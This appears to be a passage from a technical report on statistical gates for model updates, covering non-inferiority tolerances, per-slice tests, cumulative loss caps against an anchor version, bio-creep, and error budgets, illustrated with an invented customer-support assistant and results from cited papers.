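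Pairing already reduces the number of items the company needs to 3,700. If it compared the two accuracy scores as though they came from different questions, it would need about 11,100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this reduction as "free" and warns that related questions need a larger standard error. Ten rewordings of the same refund question, for instance, carry less information than ten separate questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the variation between repeated answers to the same question usually contributed more than twice as much to the standard error as the choice of problems did. Where that holds, an operator can make the test more precise by averaging several answers to each question instead of writing new questions.

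The formula is unreliable when very few answers change. If none of 200 answers changes, it gives an allowance of zero, even though the true loss could be 1.5 points. Small slices therefore need an exact method based on the counts of changed answers.

### Choosing the tolerance

An operator who picks the tolerance after seeing the result can always find one that the candidate meets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, recommends setting it beforehand, starting from the smallest difference that matters in practice. It adds that the tolerance should be smaller where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. Few developers seem to set a tolerance first. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated one in advance.

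The spread in scores between harmless retrainings is a useful guide to the tolerance. An operator can measure it by retraining the incumbent several times on the same data, changing only random settings such as the order of the examples. Random variation can be large enough to change decisions. Singh compared two compression methods and found that, in five of eight comparisons, a new random sample of the text used to tune them reversed which method scored higher. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each new version of a robot's control model differed from its parent by a standard deviation of 3.4 points on 200 trials, even though the training program had not changed. Much of that is sampling error, which a larger test would reduce.

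If the tolerance is narrower than the remaining variation between training runs, the gate will block many candidates because of that variation alone. But the variation doesn't show how much loss users should bear. If retraining alone moves accuracy by 3 points and customers can accept a loss of only 1 point, the operator needs to make training more consistent rather than widen the tolerance.

The number of extra wrong answers users receive is the loss in accuracy multiplied by the traffic. If the hypothetical assistant answers 20,000 questions a week, a true loss of 1 percentage point means 200 more wrong answers every week until someone fixes it. The company can then estimate how many repeat contacts, wrongly refused refunds and lost customers those answers cause.

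The company must weigh that harm against the value of the corrections that a block would withhold. Suppose the week's corrections concern topics that make up 4% of customers' questions. Uptake of verified corrections rose by 30 points in the invented scorecard, which would raise accuracy across all questions by 0.04 × 30, or 1.2 points. That is about 240 more right answers a week. A loss of 1.25 points on the other 96% of questions would cancel this gain. If every error is equally harmful, the tolerance should therefore be no higher than 1.25 points, because a larger loss would leave customers worse off than no update at all. The company sets it at 1 point.

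The ceiling falls if the update damages answers that matter more than the ones it fixes, or if the batch contains little of value. Corrections that affect 1% of questions, for example, would be worth only 0.3 points, and a 4,000-item test cannot rule out a loss that small. The company would do better to combine several such batches into one candidate and test that.

An operator may set a wide tolerance because the existing test is too small to support a narrower one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a tolerance of 2 points for accuracy and notes that its paired comparisons could not have supported anything smaller. That is reasonable for research on existing data, but an operator with customers to protect should choose the tolerance first and then build a test large enough for it.

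### A tolerance for each slice

A 1-point overall tolerance would not have protected the company's refund customers if gains elsewhere had been a little larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a tolerance for every slice, and their gate returns the incumbent unless the candidate passes on all of them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Keep an exact copy of the incumbent. Define the slices, the scores, the tolerances and the acceptable rate of error.
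2. Develop candidates on separate data and choose one. After this point, nobody may alter it.
3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same new test items.
4. Apply a non-inferiority test to each slice. Release the candidate if it passes them all, and otherwise keep the incumbent and end the attempt.
5. Record the result, including failures.

Keeping the incumbent is a safe fallback that needs no test, because its loss relative to itself is zero. Step 4 ends the attempt because adjusting a candidate until it passes on the same items would invalidate the error rate.

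Adding slices does not require a stricter test on each one. A candidate that is harmful on refunds still has to pass the refunds test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, however many other tests there are. But more slices make false blocks more common, because a harmless candidate has to pass every test. With four slices that each have 80% power and independent errors, a harmless candidate passes all four 41% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each slice needs about 95% power, which takes roughly 1.7 times as many items.

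Small slices are the main practical difficulty. On a slice of 200 items, with d at 6%, the allowance for sampling error is about 2.8 points. Under a 1-point tolerance, a candidate would have to gain at least four right answers to show that its accuracy had not dropped too far. For a harmless candidate to pass 80% of the time, the tolerance would have to be about 4.3 points. The company's refunds slice, with 800 items, is large enough for a tolerance of just over 2 points.

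Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem on real data. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice, and set a tolerance of 3 points with 35 to 37 test items per digit. In one experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the candidates built from it averaged about 95.5%, but the gate rejected all of them.

That outcome was mathematically inevitable. The gate used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any scores within a known range but doesn't account for how rarely two models disagree. On 36 items, the bound allows about 41 points for sampling error, so a candidate would have had to beat an already accurate incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. The experiment shows that the fallback works, but includes no example of the gate approving a useful update.

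When a slice is important but so small that no update can pass a strict test, the operator can write more items for it, or accept a wider tolerance and use the test only to detect severe damage, such as the 30-point fall in Polish described earlier. The operator can also have someone read the changed answers. If 6% of 200 answers change, there are only 12 to read, and a person can tell a harmless rewording from a wrong refund period.

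*ESCROW* (2026), a method for updating the skills of AI agents in businesses, sets its tolerance as a proportion of the original pass rate in each category. If the proportion were 5%, a category with a 90% pass rate could fall to 85.5%, and one with a 40% pass rate could fall to 38%. Weak categories can therefore fall by fewer percentage points, which is sensible if they have little to spare. However, *ESCROW* applies the limit directly to the measured pass rate, with no allowance for sampling error, so its guarantee is exact only for the cases it ran and is weaker for all others.

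### BRIDGE, a gate that demands a gain

Some gates require proof that the candidate is better. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studies false improvements, which are updates that look better on the data used to choose them but are no better on new data. An update that makes no difference counts as a false improvement, so this standard is stricter than one that rejects only harmful updates.

BRIDGE works on classifiers for tabular data, such as patient records arranged in rows and columns. In its main tests with two classes, the possible updates were 173 variations on the current model, made by moving its decision threshold or mixing in other models. The usual procedure has five steps:

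1. Train the models on 630 labelled rows, and divide another 1,800 rows into three groups of 600.
2. Pick the variation that scores best on two of the groups and measure its gain on the third. Repeat until each group has served once as the judge.
3. Pool the three sets of results and draw 20,000 random resamples from them, recalculating the gain each time. This technique, the bootstrap, shows how much the gain might vary by chance.
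4. Accept the update only if the 5th percentile of the resampled gains is above 0.5 points.
5. If the update passes, choose the best variation again using all 1,800 rows and deploy it. Otherwise keep the current model.

Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with a naive rule that accepts any measured gain, and judged both on rows neither had used. The table shows the share of accepted updates that were false improvements.

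| Data | Decisions | Naive rule | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 1,100 | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Synthetic tasks | 1,400 | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks, using past records | 2,400 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 3,700 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 datasets from the OpenML repository | 1,280 | 25.6% | 1.0% |

The new datasets and the OpenML collection are the best evidence, because Sunaryono had not used them to develop the method. Eighteen of the supporting datasets had been used in its development. The clinical result of 0% is less certain than it looks, because the 12 tasks come from only six sources. When Sunaryono treated each source as one observation, the difference between the rules could have been due to chance.

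Allowing for sampling error reduced false improvements the most. On the new datasets, the bootstrap limit alone cut them from 19.1% to 7.0%, compared with 10.2% for the half-point margin alone and 10.8% for using separate data to select and evaluate updates. Small measured gains were the least reliable. Across the five collections, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements.

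BRIDGE also rejected many good updates. It kept between 34% and 80% of the updates that the naive rule accepted and that truly gained more than half a point. On the new datasets, it deployed about 25 such updates per 100 decisions, compared with about 60 for the naive rule. Reserving part of the data for a final test produced similar rates of false improvement but kept fewer good updates, between 13 and 16 per 100.

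Requiring a gain makes sense when a better score is the only purpose of a change. *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applies this requirement to automatic corrections of forecasts, which can increase the error if the system always uses them. User corrections are also meant to teach the model things that the frozen test set may not cover, so a good batch might leave the score on that set unchanged. If the invented company required a proven half-point gain on that set, a candidate would need a measured gain of about 1.14 points, or 46 more right answers, and the gate would reject nearly every useful batch.

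The company can still require a gain on the questions it wrote to measure uptake, but a tolerance is the better rule for the frozen test set. However, a tolerance permits a small loss every week, and these losses can add up to the gradual decline known as bio-creep.

### What false blocks cost

With 4,000 items and a 1-point tolerance, the invented company's gate refuses 17% of harmless candidates on the overall score alone, or about nine a year. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a gate for robot skills rejected a similar share, 22.5%, of the candidates that had not been deliberately damaged. The rate was zero in two of the four runs and 40% and 50% in the others. The researchers did not establish whether the rejected candidates were better than the versions they would have replaced, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

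In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) measured what is lost by refusing too many updates, using a simple simulation of a robot pushing objects. The robot faced ten tasks in sequence, and each of the last eight gave it a chance to update, for a total of 256 chances over 32 runs. The gates accepted an update only if it gained at least 5 points on the new task and lost no more than 5 points on each old one. The table shows the results when each gate could use 2,000 test attempts per update.

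| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success over all tasks | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Gate using Hoeffding's inequality | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Gate using paired counts | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |
| Always update, mixing in old examples | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always update, new task only | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |

The Hoeffding gate did no better than never updating, and always updating with old examples mixed in beat both gates. But always updating on the new task alone ended slightly worse than never updating, because the robot forgot most of what it had learned. The experiment therefore counts against badly designed gates, and against strict gates where the training method already prevents forgetting, but it doesn't support removing the gate when the operator is unsure of the training method or the data.

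Much of the difficulty in approving updates came from the choice of statistics. With three comparisons to make, the Hoeffding gate needed 4,229 paired attempts on each old task to approve a candidate whose behaviour on that task had not changed. The paired gate, which counted how often the two versions gave different results, needed only 117. When Ma and Wu gave both gates the same series of 256 candidates, the paired gate accepted 81 with 2,000 attempts per update and 229 with 20,000, and none of those it accepted broke the rules. The Hoeffding gate accepted no candidates with either number of attempts.

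The simulation favours updating in some ways, since each task required only one push and one of the four candidates offered each time left old behaviour unchanged by design. Outside simulations, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that the data robots gather on their own often bring modest gains that level off and sometimes reverse.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite with a much larger model, which has 7 billion parameters and controls a simulated robot arm. They used a training method that tends to damage the model, and compared accepting every update with accepting only those that scored at least as well as the previous version. After six rounds on one set of tasks, success fell by 13.8 points when they accepted every update and still fell by 2.2 points when they applied the score requirement.

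With a training method that did work, Wang and colleagues compared the same strict gate with a relaxed one that allowed measured drops of up to 5 points. After twelve rounds, models updated under the relaxed gate scored 0.3 to 1.7 points higher, differences small enough to be chance. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points between versions, the strict gate would reject nearly half of harmless candidates and the relaxed one about 7%, yet the extra rejections made little difference to the final model. The researchers did not try the relaxed gate with the damaging method, where repeated 5-point losses would have mattered more.

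The right tolerance therefore depends on how often candidates are bad and how long each kind of mistake lasts. In the invented company, a false block delays a week's corrections, which the company can resubmit in a later batch. A false acceptance stays in the incumbent, and every later candidate inherits the damage. This justifies blocking some harmless updates, as long as the corrections in them get another chance. If a gate blocks the same good corrections every week, they never reach the model, and the company needs a larger test or a wider tolerance.

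## Capping the total damage from many accepted updates

A tolerance limits the loss from each update, but small losses can still add up. If the invented company accepts an update every week and each one actually lowers accuracy by half a point, every update is within the 1-point tolerance, yet the assistant is 26 points worse after a year. Operators therefore also need a cumulative cap, the largest total loss they will allow over all accepted updates. They measure the total loss against an anchor, a fixed earlier version that they keep for retesting.

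### Collapse under repeated edits

Research on knowledge editing shows how damage accumulates, because it applies thousands of small changes to one model and tests it along the way. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewrote up to 20,877 facts in Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Three editing methods (MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT) collapsed after about 400 edits. AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve existing knowledge, lasted about 4,000. The team also measured general language ability with standard tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Scores fell close to zero under all four methods, typically within the first 4,000 edits.

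The team traced the collapse to a feedback loop. An edit changes a weight matrix so that the internal signal for a subject produces the signal for the new answer. Edits enlarge the matrix, which leads the method to compute a larger signal for the next edit. Writing that signal enlarges the matrix again, so its size grows roughly exponentially with the number of edits. The proposed fix rescales each new signal to the size that edits to the original model typically need. With this fix, AlphaEdit lasted through the whole series of more than 20,000 edits, but MEMIT lasted only to about 1,500.

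Even the successful run did some damage. CounterFact, the benchmark that supplied the facts, also measures whether the model still gives its old answers about related facts that nobody edited. That score fell from 90 before editing to 60 after the full series of edits with the fix. An operator who monitored only general language ability would have missed most of this loss.

Collapse can also come with little warning. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100, testing the model after each round. Editing success and general ability held steady in the early rounds, fell quickly after 1,000 edits, and had almost disappeared by 2,000. MEMIT may have lasted longer here because it made 100 edits at a time. The researchers found that much of the model's general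 ability depends on a few dominant patterns in each weight matrix, which the edits gradually distorted. They propose removing the part of each edit that affects those patterns, and tested this for up to 20,000 edits.

Another approach is to stop building each edit on top of the last. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, designed an update rule that, after every edit, gives the weights that would result from applying all the edits so far to the original model at once. They proved upper limits on how far the weights can grow after t edits:

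- in proportion to t, for methods that ignore earlier edits
- in proportion to log t, for methods that try to protect earlier edits
- by a fixed amount, for their own method

The proof assumes that the signals written by each edit stay within fixed limits, an assumption that can fail as a model approaches collapse. In tests on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000, while editing success fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. An operator who retrains weekly could apply the same idea by training each candidate from the anchor on all the corrections accepted so far, instead of starting from last week's weights. This takes more computing and doesn't remove bad corrections, but it may keep the side effects of training from accumulating.

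Given these results, an operator who tested a MEMIT-edited model every 1,000 edits could have found it healthy at one test and ruined at the next. Good scores so far are therefore weak evidence of how many more edits a model can take. A collapse is so large that even a small test can detect it, provided that the operator tests every batch before release and keeps batches well below the number of edits known to cause trouble.

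Tracking the size of the weights takes little compute and can give an additional warning, but the warning may come late. In one of the experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the scores fell. An operator also cannot apply these edit counts to weekly training on user corrections, which changes a model differently than editing single facts does.

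### Bio-creep in medical software

Gradual loss is harder to detect than sudden collapse because each step can pass its test. Statisticians first described this problem, called bio-creep, in drug trials, where each new drug can pass a non-inferiority test against the previous one even though the last drug is much worse than the first.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to models that keep learning. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval. That year it proposed letting companies update their software under a protocol agreed in advance, but did not specify what the protocol should require. Feng and colleagues compared several possible rules.

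They began by defining an acceptable update. Medical tests have more than one score, such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Let m_k(f) be the score of model f on measure k, and ε_k the tolerance for that measure. A new model f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure, and

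m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one measure.

Even if every update must improve at least one score, a series of accepted updates can lower all of them. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Both are acceptable, but together they lower both scores by 1.25 points.

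The main policies differ in which earlier version the candidate has to match:

- **Reset** compares it with the last approved version.
- **Baseline** compares it with the original version.
- **BAC** compares it with every version approved so far.

BAC is named after the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. This definition covers both bio-creep and the harmful updates that pass by luck when a company runs many tests.

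In the simulations, the BAC policy kept the count below 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. It gives each candidate a share of this 0.2 as its permitted chance of error, and the share becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The policy compares the candidate with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so extra comparisons do not require stricter tests. If the window never ended, the policy would use up its allowance and could then approve almost nothing. A variant called BABR regains some of the allowance whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

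Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity; specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Slow decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Growing training data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Close to useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
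| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The slow-decline simulation ran the alternating trick described above for 200 periods. Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost roughly 1 point.

In the rise-and-fall simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline approved about 42 updates and finished 5 points below BAC. It compared proposed models with the original, which had scored 69.7%, so it accepted a model that had fallen from 80% to 75%. This comparison protects users from ending up with a model worse than the original, but not from losing later improvements.

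If the invented company's assistant improved from 90% to 94% accuracy and the only cap were 2 points below the original, accuracy could then fall to 88% without breaking the cap. That would be 6 points below the best version customers had used.

Reset did well in the rise-and-fall simulation because the declining models got worse on both measures, so they lacked the improvement the rule required. It failed when each loss came with a small gain elsewhere. User corrections often produce this pattern. For example, an update may improve answers about deliveries but damage answers about refunds.

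BAC's protection slows improvement. When the models learned from a growing pool of data, BAC approved improvements later than Reset did, and its average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower. The delay was temporary, as all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96%. In another simulation, each proposed update raised both scores 4 points above those of the current version. Over 20 periods, BAC averaged 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for Reset and 79.0% for approving everything.

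These policies assume that the people using the software stay broadly the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed so much that the better of two models in one period could be the worse one later. BAC then ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. They conclude that no policy of this kind can control errors forever without giving up many useful updates. They suggest a thorough expert review of the model every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

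*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) handles changing populations by letting the system decline to answer. Each refusal counts as a fixed loss δ, which for a support assistant could be the cost of passing the question to a member of staff. The method runs many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It refuses more often when all the available models look unreliable. Feng proved that the average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a chosen margin, even if the population reacts to the model's predictions.

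The proof requires a known limit on how much the population can change from one period to the next, and correct answers for a random sample of cases in every period. A sudden change, such as a new product that triples the number of questions about faults, could break the first condition. The guarantee also covers the average over the whole time, so a single month can still be very bad. Still, the proof suggests a useful option for the invented company, which could send refund questions to staff while it checks whether an update has damaged those answers.

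### A second test for the invented assistant

If every weekly candidate in the invented example truly loses 0.3 points, the company's 1-point test against the incumbent would pass each one about 56% of the time, because it allows measured drops of up to 0.36 points. The company would accept about 29 of them in a year and lose nearly 9 points. None of these would count as a false acceptance, because each candidate's true loss is below the 1-point limit.

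The company can also test each candidate against the anchor, here the version in service at the start of the year, and cap the cumulative drop at 2 points, or 400 more wrong answers a week. Versions further apart usually differ on more items, so suppose the candidate and the anchor differ on 10% of items instead of 6%. The standard error is then √(0.10 / 4,000), or 0.5 points, and the allowance for sampling error is 0.82 points, so a candidate passes if it scores no more than 1.18 points below the anchor.

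| Acceptance | True total loss | Chance of passing the anchor test |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 points | 96% |
| 2nd | 0.6 points | 88% |
| 3rd | 0.9 points | 71% |
| 4th | 1.2 points | 48% |
| 5th | 1.5 points | 26% |
| 6th | 1.8 points | 11% |
| 7th | 2.1 points | 3% |

After about four acceptances, the anchor test blocks most further candidates. A few more will pass by luck if the company keeps trying every week, but the loss over the year is about 2 points instead of 9. The test rejects few good updates while the assistant is undegraded, since a candidate exactly as good as the anchor passes 99% of the time. But once the total loss reaches 1.2 points, even a harmless update has only a 50% chance of passing, because it inherits the earlier damage.

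The calculation assumes that the company draws new test items each week. If the test set is frozen, the gate tends to accept candidates that happen to do well on those items, which also inflates their scores in the comparison with the anchor. In this example, the accepted candidates would show an average loss of 0.03 points each on the frozen items, but their true average loss would be 0.3. After 29 accepted candidates, the measured total would still be under 1 point, and the anchor test would usually pass.

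The company also has to decide when it may move the anchor, because each move allows another 2 points of loss. If the company made the latest version the new anchor every quarter, the assistant could lose 8 points in a year without breaking the cap. The company should therefore move the anchor only after reviewers have found the losses so far acceptable or the company has repaired them. The periodic expert reviews that Feng and colleagues recommend would suit this purpose.

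When company policy changes, the company has to drop the outdated questions from this comparison too. Otherwise, a candidate's gains from learning the new policy, which the anchor was never trained on, could mask a real loss.

### Anchors for each kind of question

An overall cap, like an overall score, can hide losses on rare questions. An operator could compare each candidate update with the best total score so far, which would protect later gains as well as the starting level. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUARD* that this limits the total loss to the chosen tolerance but does not limit the loss on any single task.

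Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, therefore apply the limit to each category separately. Their work concerns systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, but the mathematics applies equally to updated weights. A candidate has to pass two checks:

average gain over the incumbent ≥ τ

measured score in category c ≥ a_c − η, for every category

Here τ is a required gain, η is the tolerance, and a_c is the anchor's score in category c. Hamm and Zhang compare three anchors: the current version, the starting version, and a list of the highest scores measured so far for any accepted version in each category.

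Losses can add up when each update is compared only with the current version. For example, a hypothetical assistant answers 90% of refund questions and 60% of product-fault questions correctly. Each update lowers refund accuracy by 5 points and raises product-fault accuracy by 6, so the average rises by half a point. With τ at half a point and η at 5 points, a gate that compares each update with the current version accepts six in a row. Refund accuracy falls to 60%, while the average rises from 75% to 78%. A gate that compares refund accuracy with its starting value accepts the first update and blocks the second.

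Hamm and Zhang proved that, with the starting anchor, no category's true score can fall more than η + 2ε below its true starting score, where ε is the largest error in any measurement. The error counts twice because the anchor's and the candidate's measured scores may each be off by up to ε. With the record anchor, the same limit applies to the fall from the best earlier version in each category. Neither limit grows with the number of updates.

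The proof covers only the categories that the operator measures. It assumes that test items are independent, that the scoring method doesn't change, and that the operator either uses new items for each decision or strictly limits what the developers learn from old ones. If the scoring method can be wrong by up to β, the limit grows by 2β.

The guarantee is also loose at realistic test sizes. For four categories with 1,000 items each and a 0.1% chance of error at each decision, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 7 points. A 2-point tolerance would then guarantee only that no category falls by more than about 16 points. When Hamm and Zhang enforced the proof's conditions with 100 items per category, their simulations accepted one update in 18,000 runs.

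They therefore also tested less strict settings, with 100 items per category and a smaller required gain. In the table, a category counts as lost if it fell more than 20 points below its starting score in any deployed version. In the simulations, improvements in some categories strongly conflicted with others. In the language-model experiment, Qwen3-4B rewrote a prompt shared by six kinds of puzzle, with 50 chances to update in each run.

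| Rule | Simulated runs that lost a category | Language-model runs that lost a category | Average gain, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher average | 40–98% | 7 of 15 | 44 points |
| Compare categories with the current version | 20–58% | 0 of 15 | 34 points |
| Compare categories with the starting version | Under 1% | 0 of 15 | 37 points |
| Compare categories with the records | Under 1% | 0 of 15 | 34 points |

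The language-model runs show that checking categories helps, but not which anchor is best, because each run accepted only about four updates under the current-version rule, too few for losses to build up. The simulations are better evidence about the anchor because they had 300 chances to update.

None of the losses in the language-model runs was visible in the final prompt. In one run, the first accepted update raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% but lowered accuracy on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. Later updates repaired the damage, but real users would have had the damaged version in the meantime. An operator who compares only this year's final version with last year's would miss such losses, so the anchor test has to run on every candidate.

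Records protect gains made after the starting version, which the starting anchor does not. In up to 66% of simulated runs with the starting anchor, some category fell more than 20 points below its best level, compared with at most 2% with records. But a record turns every gain into a new minimum, so updates can stall when each useful one reverses a little of an earlier gain. The invented company could sensibly hold most slices to their starting scores and use records for refunds and account security, where mistakes are expensive.

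The record score also rises by chance. If the company accepted 30 equally good versions and tested each on a new set of 800 refund questions, the highest score would probably be about 2 points above their true accuracy. Later candidates would then have to match an accuracy that no version actually had. The company can avoid most of this problem by keeping the version that set the record and retesting it alongside each candidate on new questions.

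### Spending a loss budget

Under a loss budget, each accepted update uses up part of a fixed total, B, and the operator stops accepting updates when nothing is left. *Adapt Only When It Pays* (2026) applies such a budget to forecasting models, where the operator knows in advance how much of the budget each update will use. The system can therefore guarantee that the total stays within B by refusing any update that would exceed the remaining budget.

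Accuracy losses are harder to budget because the operator sees only noisy measurements of them. Suppose the invented company has a budget of 2 points and subtracts the measured loss of each update it accepts, counting gains as zero. If every candidate truly loses 0.3 points, the budget lasts about 30 weeks, by which time the assistant's true loss is about 5 points. If every candidate is harmless, the budget still runs out after about 36 weeks. The gate accepts an update only if its measured drop is below 0.36 points, so most of what the company subtracts is sampling error.

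The company could instead measure each accepted update again on new items and count the measured change, whether a gain or a loss, toward the budget. The measurement errors would then partly cancel, but the uncertainty in the total would still grow with each update. After 16 updates, the sum has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for one direct comparison with the anchor. This budget is therefore mainly useful when the operator can no longer make a fair comparison with the anchor, for example because most of the company's policies have since changed.

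A budget that ignores gains is also stricter than a cap on net loss. If an assistant loses half a point one week and regains it the next, its net loss is zero, but it has used half a point of budget. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its bounds for self-modifying agents, where the sum of the changes along the way can exceed the difference between the first and last versions. The benefit of the stricter rule is that the fall from any earlier version to any later one, including from the best version, cannot exceed the sum of the true losses accepted between them.

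Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, proved a result that connects accepted losses to the final outcome. Their method, TRUST, tests each change that an AI agent proposes to its own prompts, memory and tools. Write L_t for the true loss from candidate t (zero if it is an improvement), A_t for whether the gate accepts it (1 or 0), ε for the tolerance and α_t for the permitted chance of wrongly accepting a loss larger than ε. With enough test items n, the expected gain G after all the rounds satisfies

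G ≥ (1 − e^(−κn)) · P − Σ E[A_t · min(L_t, ε) + α_t · max(L_t − ε, 0)]

where P is the expected total gain from all the improvements proposed, κ is a positive constant and E means the expected value. The first part says that a large enough test wastes almost none of the good proposals. The sum subtracts the losses within the tolerance that the gate accepted, and then the losses beyond it, which count for little when α_t is small.

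The theorem assumes that the bias from reusing test items stays within an allowance the operator sets, and that each test uses only a small part of a large pool of items. The chance that no proposal is an improvement must also shrink towards zero as the tests grow, which an operator who receives a long run of bad corrections cannot rely on.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem does not cap the total loss. Each accepted update can subtract up to ε, so T updates can subtract up to T times ε. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used a tolerance of 10 points over 30 rounds, which would in principle permit losses larger than the whole scale.

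The results were far better than that. Across six combinations of task and model, with five runs each, the largest fall from an earlier version averaged 0.05 points with TRUST, compared with 5 points for a rule that accepted any higher score. The final gain with TRUST averaged 24.8 points. Careful tests can therefore prevent most declines in practice over 30 rounds, but they do not replace a cap for a system that updates every week for years.

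TRUST's budget limits how often harmful updates get through, as does the bad approval count. Gao and colleagues set the budget so that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates would lose 10 points of accuracy or more. An operator who has promised customers a minimum level of accuracy also needs to limit the total accuracy lost.

### When the score rises and the model gets worse

All these caps rely on the test showing some sign of the loss. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that a test can show no sign of it at any step. They distinguish a model's true score, which depends on everything it might do, from a bounded score, which a test can compute within a fixed limit on time or effort. They construct a series of k updates in which the bounded score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

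For example, suppose an assistant can solve 20 difficult problems, but too slowly for the test to count any of them. Each update makes it solve one problem fast enough to count and makes it forget how to solve another. After ten updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of problems it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Comparing the new version with the original, the best so far or the records would not reveal this loss, because the test score has never gone down.

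The proof shows that such a decline is possible, but not how common it is. The conditions for it are ordinary. If the invented company's test scores only the assistant's first reply, weekly training could improve first replies while damaging long conversations about complicated refunds. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a larger budget. The company could do this by having staff work through full conversations with both the anchor and the current version every few months, and counting any loss they find towards the cumulative cap.

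## Testing every update on the same data

The error rates calculated so far apply to a single test. When a gate runs every week on the same questions, each test is another chance for a harmful update to pass by luck. The model also gradually becomes fitted to those questions, because the gate uses them to select updates. Writing new questions every week would prevent this fitting, but harmful updates would still get another chance to pass with each test.

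### Fifty-two chances of a false acceptance

Suppose every weekly candidate in the invented example loses 1 point, exactly the tolerance. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so over 52 weeks the company should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false acceptances, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives the general formula 1 − (1 − η)^G for the chance that at least one of G bad updates passes, when each has a probability η of passing. That chance approaches 1 as G grows, even if every update is tested on new data.

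Most of the extra risk comes from losses close to the tolerance. If every candidate lost 1.5 points, the chance of at least one passing the 4,000-item test during the year would be about 8%. If every candidate lost 2 points, the chance would be under 0.1% on that test but about 30% on a 400-item test.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each weekly test then has a 0.096% chance of error, and the multiplier for sampling error rises from 1.645 to 3.10. For 80% power with a 1-point tolerance, the company would need

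n = (3.10 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 9,300

items instead of 3,700. If it kept its 4,000 items, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by 0.2 points to pass, and about 70% of harmless candidates would fail. That is a high price for excluding losses barely over the tolerance, which the cumulative cap also limits. The correction is easier to justify where a single false acceptance is serious, such as on the account security questions.

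### Spending an error budget

The 5% in this calculation is an error budget, the maximum allowed probability of at least one false acceptance over the whole series of tests. It differs from a loss budget, which limits lost accuracy.

An equal split works only if the operator knows how many tests there will be. For an open-ended series, the operator can give test number t the fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) of the budget. The first test gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the budget. But the later shares become very small. By week 52 the invented company could allow only a 0.0018% chance of error, and the test would need about 14,800 items.

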